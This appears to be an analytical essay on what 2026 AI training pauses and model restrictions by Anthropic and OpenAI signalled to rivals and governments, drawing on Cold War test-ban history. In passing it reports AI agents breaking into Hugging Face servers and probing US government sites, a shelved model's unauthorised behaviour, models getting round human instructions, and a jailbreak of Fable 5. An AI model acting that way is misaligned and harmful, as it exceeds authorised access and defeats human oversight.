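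A pause may reveal less about capability to an observer who is already well informed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared 25 days before Amodei announced the November delay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR described three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Staff using the best of them estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

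Suppose a reader of that assessment already put the chance of a leap at 0.90, with danger still present in 60% of leaps and in under 5% of other cases. A pause would mainly inform this reader about danger, raising its probability from 0.54 to 0.88, while the probability of a leap would rise only from 0.90 to 0.99.

### How a stated reason changes the inference

A developer's stated reason should change what observers believe only if the developer would be less likely to give that reason when it was false. Suppose a developer that pauses has an 80% chance of saying no incident was involved if it has found no danger, and a 20% chance if it has. Given the probabilities in the table, observers who hear this should lower their probability of a leap from 0.51 to about 0.35, and of danger from 0.68 to about 0.35. If developers would say it whatever they had found, neither figure should change.

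Proving the danger can strengthen the message to race. If a developer publishes conclusive evidence of danger, observers who start from the table's probabilities should raise their belief in a leap from 0.51 to 0.65, while those who think leaps and danger are unrelated should lower theirs from 0.21 to 0.12. A developer that wants to warn others without encouraging them to race would therefore need to show that the danger did not come from a leap. But if it convinced everyone that it had made no leap, belief in danger would fall from 0.68 to 0.48.

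Of the year's slowdowns, OpenAI's August pause had the most detailed explanation. Hugging Face had itself detected the break-in, so OpenAI was not the only source of evidence for the danger, and OpenAI published a technical report on the attack later that month. Heath, for one, presented the pause as a response to a danger.

The attack also showed that OpenAI's agents could exploit a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. Rivals would have learned this even if OpenAI had never paused, so the pause probably added little to any fear of a breakthrough.

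OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, so the public had to rely more on OpenAI's account. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A rival could infer that OpenAI had a stronger model it could not fully control, which would be both a breakthrough and a danger. KTVU listed the decision among incidents in which models had got round human instructions. Mowshowitz was looking ahead to version 6.2 within weeks, apparently treating the problem as a setback with one model.

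Amodei attributed the November delay to a higher standard and said no incident had prompted it, which left open whether Anthropic had made a breakthrough or expected its next model to be dangerous. Commentators disagreed widely about its meaning. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported a view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan American site, described a campaign for rules that would suit Anthropic.

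Some investors may have thought Anthropic had made a breakthrough. Before the essay, a rumour spread that the company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. In *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that investors had apparently bought security shares because they believed Anthropic might have an AI that could cripple the web. On the day of the essay, Reuters reported that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%, according to 정. A six-week training delay gives investors little reason to buy shares in those companies, so the encryption news was probably affecting prices that day.

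Anthropic's finding was much less alarming than the rumour. It published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to keep data safe from future quantum computers. Its models had found a theoretical attack, but even a future quantum computer would need extraordinary resources to carry it out. Head Topics reported the finding and the delay in a single headline, *Anthropic says AI found method to crack quantum-safe encryption, delays next model*. A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had delayed its next model because of the finding. Amodei had given no specific reason for the delay that would have ruled this out.

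Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so a six-week delay suggests that it did not believe this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explained why Anthropic might keep going even if it thought the risk was high. The company might think AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome unless it made competitors much more careful. A company that reasons this way could be very worried and still announce only a short delay.

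### What a pause reveals about a lead

If a developer's policy is to hold back only while it is ahead, as Anthropic's is in some circumstances, rivals can infer from a pause under that policy that the developer thinks it has a lead. The pause's length can also help them estimate the size of that lead. Suppose a rival thinks the leader is between 0 and 12 weeks ahead, with every value equally likely, so six weeks on average. The leader is known never to pause for longer than its lead, and it announces a six-week pause. The rival can now infer that the lead was at least six weeks and, on average, nine. If the pause uses up six weeks of the lead, the rival will end up three weeks behind on average, instead of the six it had expected.

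The rival has therefore learned that the leader was further ahead than it thought, but also that it now has a better chance of catching up. That would encourage it to race, especially if it inferred that the leader had made a breakthrough.

The end of such a pause is harder to interpret. A leader following this policy might resume because it had made its model safe, or because it had lost its lead. A rival might guess the reason from its own progress, but a government would struggle to tell.

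*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attributes a more extreme version of this policy to Anthropic. In CA23's view, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then plans to pause, spend its lead on alignment research, and afterwards let AI improve itself very quickly. Anyone who accepts this theory would find a long pause extremely alarming, because it would mean Anthropic thought it had reached the limit of what it could control.

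The November delay does not fit that theory well. CA23, written the day before Amodei's essay, predicted that Anthropic would have less than a month of lead to use, but the delay lasted at least six weeks. Anthropic may have had a longer lead than CA23 predicted, or the delay may have used up less than six weeks of it because other research continued. The simplest explanation is that CA23 describes a different kind of pause.

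RogerDearnaley drew the milder conclusion that Anthropic and OpenAI worried less than before about Chinese developers catching up, partly because AI was now noticeably speeding up the American companies' own research. On this reading, Anthropic could delay because it felt less threatened by those rivals.

The essay itself provides some support for this. Mowshowitz summarised Amodei as saying that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei was defending a law that would bind every leading American developer, and an advantage over China does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google.

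The stated purpose of the delay also suggests that Anthropic was still worried about rivals catching up in another way. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Chinese developers have more reason to steal a model's weights when they can no longer learn much from its outputs. Anthropic may therefore have worried less about imitation and more about theft.

### The publication dilemma

A developer could spare outsiders this guesswork by publishing the evidence that frightened it, as some critics of vague pauses have demanded. But that evidence may also show rivals how to build whatever caused the danger. Anthropic faced a similar problem with METR's assessment. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public, and Anthropic told METR that its heavy redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

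Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that revealing exactly what was speeding up the company's research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Protecting the public or protecting profits could explain the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

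Redacting the details did not stop the conclusion from spreading. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He hadn't expected them to be surprised, since people with inside information had already been warning of this. Rivals didn't learn how Anthropic had sped up, but they learned that an independent group thought it had roughly doubled its pace, which may be enough to make some of them try harder.

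The dilemma is less severe for some kinds of evidence. OpenAI could explain how its agents had broken into Hugging Face without revealing how it had trained them. A developer can often describe how a model misbehaved in a test without saying how it built the model. It can disclose much less if the danger comes from a new training method, because explaining the danger may show others how to reproduce the method.

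A developer could partly address this problem by showing its evidence only to people who will not use it to build a rival model. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's proposed law would let developers share sensitive parts of their risk assessments with independent evaluators or regulators without having to publish them. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could then examine the evidence and tell the public whether the danger was real.

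METR has already shown how a reader with private access can help. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more. The public version wasn't false, but only someone who had seen both could have known how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

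This arrangement still requires the public to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Hot Air claimed that the people likely to do the auditing have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and readers who believe that will not be persuaded by the auditors. A foreign government might distrust an American institute even more. If officials in Beijing heard that Washington had privately confirmed a danger in an unreleased model, they could well conclude that the model was powerful enough to matter, and officials in Washington might conclude the same.

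Anthropic's encryption research shows another limit of private disclosure. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* reports that outside cryptographers and the US government helped with the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had known about the finding for some time, and on the Friday before the papers came out he wrote that it posed no imminent danger to any encryption system in use. The rumour about RSA-2048 still spread over the weekend, although the research had not touched RSA. People had evidently heard that there was a secret finding, and they imagined it was worse than it was.

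Anthropic could publish this finding fairly safely because nobody yet has a quantum computer capable of using it. Publishing a dangerous training method would be riskier because rivals already have the chips to try it.

A developer could instead publish the test that its model failed and keep the training method secret. Rivals could run the test on their own models, and any rival whose model failed would have evidence of danger without relying on the developer's word. But if the danger appears only in more capable models, the rivals' models would pass. The rivals might then conclude that their own models were safe for now and that the developer had built a more capable one.

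## What rivals did when one developer slowed

After each slowdown of 2026, rival developers could copy it, ignore it or try to take advantage of it. Most of their public reactions prove very little about which they chose. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that restraint was needed, and Google kept launching models that it had probably been preparing for months.

### OpenAI's replies

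In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He left limits on the speed of progress for companies and governments to set together later, partly because, he wrote, some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". That month, the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

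That promise is the clearest example of one developer copying another, because Altman was answering a specific proposal from a named rival. But he promised access for evaluators, which doesn't require a company to train models more slowly. If OpenAI does let evaluators in, Anthropic's example may not be the only reason. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later in September, and Amodei wrote that this voluntary agreement advocated similar steps across the industry.

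Altman raised the idea of a joint slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. On 11 September, the day before the essay, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed it with staff that week. He told them that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, though some might refuse. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may have less to lose from slowing down.

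Earlier in the year, Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing", according to a June commentary from Fudan University. After that remark, but before he agreed with Amodei in September, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for writing his essay. Altman may also have been reacting to the attack rather than to Anthropic.

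On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the company's most specific proposal. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction.

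GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, where lower is better, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

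Pachocki was partly answering Anthropic, since he linked to Amodei's September essay when he called for shared safety measures. He did not mention Anthropic's training delay, which had been public for nearly four weeks. His proposal to use perplexity as a safety metric would also leave developers plenty of room to keep making their models more capable. He acknowledged that training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI had also measured its perplexity scores on internal code that other companies don't have. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other developer as agreeing.

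Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But it changed only what OpenAI disclosed, not what it trained. The scores had been improving much faster in 2026 than before, which Pachocki attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay had appeared earlier that day. They called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) treated the statement as OpenAI's response to Amodei. The timing supports this, but Pachocki had already set out much of the proposal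 eight days earlier, so OpenAI may have been planning the statement anyway.

The statement also did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman cited the September pause and its "real competitive cost" as evidence of OpenAI's restraint. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that the company would keep publishing its perplexity scores. Press accounts mentioned no new delay to a training run and no waiting period like Anthropic's.

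### Developers that carried on

Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei most wants to slow. The launches show that Google kept releasing models when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, but not that it sped up.

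At Meta and xAI, the chief executives' statements about slowing down were a poor guide to the companies' actions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, but he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's September essay by posting "Dario is right", but made no commitment on xAI's behalf. xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its pause in reinforcement learning, so the release could not have been a response to that announcement.

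### Why a launch proves so little

A company usually plans a major release months ahead because it has to train and test the model, reserve computing power and prepare customers. A launch during a rival's pause therefore probably results from decisions the company made before the pause.

The Fudan commentary says that frontier development had not slowed around the release of Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement, and gives Google's Gemma 4 12B as an example. But Google introduced that model on 3 June, the day before Anthropic published the report, so the example doesn't show what rivals did afterward.

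OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, and the company had not announced a new release date by the end of November. Anything that Google, Meta or xAI launched in those nine weeks therefore coincided with OpenAI's slowdown, whatever the reason for the launch.

A model launch soon after a rival's pause is weak evidence that the pause made a developer race harder. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Google is racing harder because a rival paused. Suppose also that the chance of Google launching a model in the next five weeks is 90% if it is racing harder for that reason and 80% if it is not. A launch should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 53%. A statement by Google to investors that it is raising its spending because a rival has paused could be much stronger evidence. If the chance of such a statement is 20% when Google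 is racing harder for that reason and 1% when it is not, the estimate should rise from 50% to 95%.

Evidence of that kind could come from an earnings call, or from internal messages that a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry made public. A changed schedule would also help. If Google had told customers in early October to expect a model in January, then moved it up to November after reading Anthropic's prospectus, earlier plans would not easily explain the change, especially if Google had also skipped tests it normally ran. An observer would still need to rule out other causes, such as a launch by a different competitor.

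Google had other reasons to hurry. In early August, before OpenAI announced its larger pauses, Google was moving its AI leadership to California to speed up work on Gemini, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). It had pledged to spend up to about $205 billion in 2026 and was under pressure after delays and the loss of staff. If Google had announced the same reorganisation in December, many people would probably have attributed it to Anthropic's delay.

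The public evidence is also skewed, because a company that slows down in response to a rival's slowdown can expect praise for saying so, while one that speeds up has good reason to keep quiet. It may shorten its safety tests or move chips to a bigger training run without outsiders noticing. The lack of known cases of a rival speeding up because of a pause is therefore only weak evidence that none did.

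### Chinese developers and commentators

There is less evidence about Chinese developers. On 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its pause, DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model, according to Bloomberg. Developing a model takes far longer than three days, so at most the announcement affected the release date. English-language coverage of the November delay contains a lot of American speculation about Chinese developers but very little from the developers themselves.

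The Fudan commentary, one Chinese reading of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos, treats the decision as part of a long effort to build the company's reputation for safety and strengthen its market position. It notes that Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations in April, including Microsoft and Google, and to about 150 by June, including NATO. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations.

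A Chinese reader who accepts this account would believe that Anthropic kept a dangerous model from the public while helping an American spy agency use it. That reader could conclude that the model was powerful without believing that Anthropic was restraining itself. The Fudan authors argued that no state was inclined to limit itself voluntarily, and that companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing to improve their models in private. They did not call for China to speed up in response.

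This is close to the sceptical view, but the authors are university researchers and cannot speak for Chinese developers. They also wrote in June, before OpenAI's pauses and the November delay, and mainly discussed Anthropic's call for everyone to pause rather than a pause by Anthropic itself. Their commentary suggests how some Chinese readers might interpret a later slowdown, but it does not show how anyone actually interpreted one.

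### When nuclear powers stopped testing first

Nuclear testing is better evidence of how rivals respond, because outsiders can detect most tests and historians can read many of the governments' internal discussions. Three times during the Cold War, the Soviet Union or the United States stopped some or all of its tests before the other had agreed to do the same.

| Who stopped first | What it stopped | How the other side read it | What followed |
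|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 31 March 1958 | All its tests | As propaganda, just after a large Soviet series and just before a planned American one | The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September; from November all three stopped for almost three years |
| United States, 10 June 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, as long as other states held none | As a serious move towards an agreement | The two countries and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
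| Soviet Union, 6 August 1985 | All its tests | As propaganda, after what Washington called a speeding-up of Soviet tests | The United States tested more than 20 times, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |

The 1958 case has the same timing problem as Google's launches. The United States began a long series of tests in the Pacific four weeks after the Soviet announcement, but it had planned the series well in advance. There is good evidence, however, that the prospect of a halt, which the United States had itself proposed, changed the schedule of another American series that autumn. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same, and the United States then hurried through 37 tests in Nevada before that date.

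The Soviet suspension did not directly stop Western tests, but it added to the pressure on Eisenhower to negotiate. He proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations. They met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. Eisenhower offered a moratorium the day after they finished. Public fear of radioactive fallout was also pushing him to negotiate, so the Soviet suspension was probably only one cause of the moratorium. The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

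Kennedy gave up much less in 1963 when he suspended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States had not tested there since the previous November, and it continued to test underground. Yet Khrushchev praised the speech announcing the suspension, Soviet newspapers printed it, and the two governments had a test ban treaty within eight weeks. The suspension was not the only reason for the treaty. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

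Gorbachev gave up the most and got the least in return. He kept extending his suspension of nuclear tests until it had lasted almost nineteen months, and in that time American weapons designers could learn from tests while Soviet designers could not. Reagan's government kept testing because it thought it needed tests to develop new weapons and check that existing ones worked, so proof that Gorbachev was sincere would not have removed the need.

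The size of the sacrifice mattered less than the theory of costly signals might suggest. Kennedy gave up little by pausing atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, but the gesture worked because Khrushchev already wanted a limited agreement and each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI development before negotiating with China. But in 1963 the talks were arranged before the pause began, which gave the Soviet Union an immediate way to respond.

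Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear testing led to an unusual form of verification. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The American government had not agreed to stop testing, but independent American scientists could now help confirm that the Soviet Union had stopped. An AI developer could similarly let evaluators chosen by a rival or a foreign government confirm that it had delayed a training run, though it would have to trust them with valuable secrets.

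AI companies are in a harder position than nuclear powers. Only three countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1958, while an AI developer that stops may face half a dozen capable competitors. A country that skips a year of tests keeps its existing weapons, but a company that stops can lose customers to a rival within days. Outsiders also can't detect a training run as reliably as a nuclear explosion. Competition law may also prevent companies from making the kind of agreement that governments can make.

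Companies also have some advantages. Governments can impose the same rule on all of them, which no authority could do to the Soviet Union and the United States. Competition for recruits may also spread responsible practices, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz welcomes that effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He adds that a company that leads the field to set an example also encourages its rivals to race.

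### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a method for states that wanted to reduce tension but did not trust each other. He thought each side in the Cold War interpreted the other's actions in the worst possible way, so a single concession would look like a trick or a sign of weakness. He expected a long series of small concessions to be harder to dismiss.

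Under Osgood's method, a government announces each step in advance, explains that the step is meant to reduce tension and invites a response. It then takes the step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. It chooses steps that the other side can check and that leave its own defences intact, and it keeps taking them for a while even without a response. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the other side tries to exploit a step, the government resists firmly and then returns to making small concessions. Unlike with a conditional commitment, the government moves first, and only the size of later steps depends on the response.

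The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that events after Kennedy's speech broadly followed this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged several small concessions in the summer and autumn of 1963, the most important of which was the test ban. Etzioni's evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single case, and both leaders already had reasons to cooperate.

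Anthropic's actions in 2026 followed some of Osgood's advice. It began with evaluators, a step that gave up little of its lead, and moved on to a training delay and the 14-day wait. The wait is short, and Anthropic can repeat it with each new model. UA.News reported that Amodei might lengthen it over time. But rivals can't check the delay or the wait for themselves, and Amodei did not ask them for a particular response. He asked Congress for a law, and said on X that he had described Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others".

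Anthropic could have made it easier for rivals to respond by promising to extend its wait to 30 days if one other leading developer adopted the 14-day version. OpenAI and Google would then have known what they could do and what they would get in return. If neither had accepted, outsiders would have learned more from that than from another Gemini launch.

OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores is also close to what Osgood had in mind. OpenAI announced a small sacrifice, made it without waiting for anyone else, and gave rivals an obvious way to reciprocate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic could respond by publishing comparable scores, but this would give all its competitors a better idea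 of how far ahead or behind they were.

Osgood's method depends on a margin of safety that AI companies may not have. He thought a nuclear power could safely make small concessions because it could still retaliate if the other side took advantage of them. A developer only a few months ahead has no comparable protection. He also assumed both sides were trapped in a race that neither wanted. Altman and Amodei often describe AI development this way, but a rival that thinks it can win has much less reason to answer one concession with another.

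## What governments did when a developer held back

Governments, unlike rival developers, can make every developer slow down at once, and the warning view depends on their doing so. In 2026, officials often acted soon after a developer held something back, but most of that year's slowdowns followed an attack, a fault or a new ability that would have worried officials anyway.

### Claude Mythos

Mythos is the clearest test because Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was itself news. On 7 April, the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted the banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos or similar models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. The two officials were responding to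 what the model could do, and they didn't have to infer the danger from the restriction because Anthropic had already discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the government.

Government officials didn't need to trust Anthropic either. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting* reported that a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's plea against the label the day after the meeting with bank CEOs.

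One American official, White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett, did cite the restriction. In an interview reported by Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay (2026) in *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*, he said the government was taking every step it could to protect people, including Anthropic's holding back the public release until officials had sorted everything out. According to Amodei, the hold had begun in February, so Hassett was presenting a company's decision as part of the government's response. Officials who can present a company's decision this way may feel less need for new rules.

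In Germany, Claudia Plattner, who heads the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), also talked mostly about the model's abilities. ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* reported that she expected upheaval in how people deal with software flaws. Her agency had not tested Mythos but had learned something about it from the developers. She came closest to discussing the restriction when she asked how long such powerful tools would stay on the open market, which she said raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty. The German digital ministry sounded calmer. According to *KI findet Schwachstellen*, its spokesman said that the case showed how fast AI tools were developing and that the ministry was watching closely.

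Her April statement gives little support to the June LessWrong author's idea that the decision to withhold Mythos mattered more than its hacking skills.

In May, Plattner told German lawmakers in a closed meeting that Chinese companies such as Alibaba seemed close to matching Mythos, according to Politico reporting relayed in Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*. Several Chinese developers had stopped updating models they used to publish openly, and she thought they might have continued the work in private. Her reasoning is close to what the racing view predicts, since she took a company's silence as a possible sign of strength, although these companies had stopped publishing rather than developing.

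### Europe asks for access

Officials elsewhere in Europe often discussed the restriction, mainly because it left them out. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said on 4 May that the EU was in contact with Anthropic and that he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences (The Star, *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*, 2026). Eight days later, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks and governments still had no access. Most organisations with access were American. OpenAI had just shared its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with EU authorities, and the White House was uneasy about Anthropic sharing Mythos more widely.

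British and American agencies had access to Mythos, and Plattner's agency had to rely on them. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, asking for a European plan to reduce the hacking risk. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, wanted Europe to build its own AI-based defences so it would not depend on companies like Anthropic.

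The restriction itself therefore gave some European officials a reason to want a European equivalent, because they worried about depending on an American supplier. This differs somewhat from the warning view, in which a government infers a breakthrough from a pause, but either reaction can lead a government to spend more on AI.

### The strictest controls followed a release

The US government took a much tougher step in June, after Anthropic had stopped holding back. Within days of the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The department did not publish the directive, but Anthropic said it required the company to cut off everyone who was not a US national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality,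 so it switched both models off for everybody.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers had shown that it worked on Fable 5 and could potentially get the model to help with cyberattacks. On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a small group of approved government bodies and partner organisations.

Officials soon restricted OpenAI as well. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials decided that the model's capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic. By 18 July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from either developer, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin,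 2026).

The government restricted both companies' models because of what they might help people do, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos for months and OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 when officials stepped in. Anthropic's restraint may have contributed indirectly, because officials had by then spent two months thinking about Mythos and might otherwise have paid less attention to a jailbreak.

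The controls restricted who could use a model but did not limit how fast a company could build the next one. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described mounting criticism of them at the end of June. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for more technological independence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Fortune's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) described other countries hurrying to secure AI of their own. That scramble followed an order from Washington, though it could be mistaken for a reaction to Anthropic's caution.

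### After OpenAI's pauses

Four official actions became public in September, after OpenAI had paused some of its work over the attack on Hugging Face.

| Official action | Date | Stated subject | Timing relative to OpenAI's pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry, opened by Josh Hawley | By 11 September | The attack on Hugging Face | About three weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause |
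| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into several developers | Confirmed on 30 September | AI safety | Began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 25 September | Sharing information about AI dangers | Announced on the day OpenAI's September pause made the news |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Four days after that news |

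The attack prompted the Senate inquiry. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) identifies the breach as the inquiry's subject, and by then detailed reports had shown how many of OpenAI's agents took part. The August pause may have made the attack look more serious, but a senator had reason enough to investigate a break-in at another company without it.

The FTC inquiry began before the pauses that followed the attack, so it cannot have been a response to them. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI stopped training over the attack only after that disclosure. The inquiry also covered the industry in general, so whether a company slowed down did not determine whether it came under scrutiny.

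The channel with China came out of President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, China's leader. Governments usually prepare such agreements well before the leaders meet, so a pause announced the same day is very unlikely to have influenced this one. The earlier incidents, and perhaps OpenAI's August pause, could have. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

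The White House Accord is harder to judge. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it the day after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and they may have signed sooner because of the run of bad news. But its terms are closer to Amodei's 12 September proposal for evaluators than to a pause, and a company could follow all of them without slowing down.

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case of a pause and an incident coming together, and federal agencies talked only about the incident. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Department of Education had found no evidence of harm to its website or databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents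 probed U.S. government sites*. Both agencies were reassuring the public about their own systems, which didn't require an opinion on whether OpenAI should keep training.

### "We can't pause"

On 8 September, Bessent argued against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

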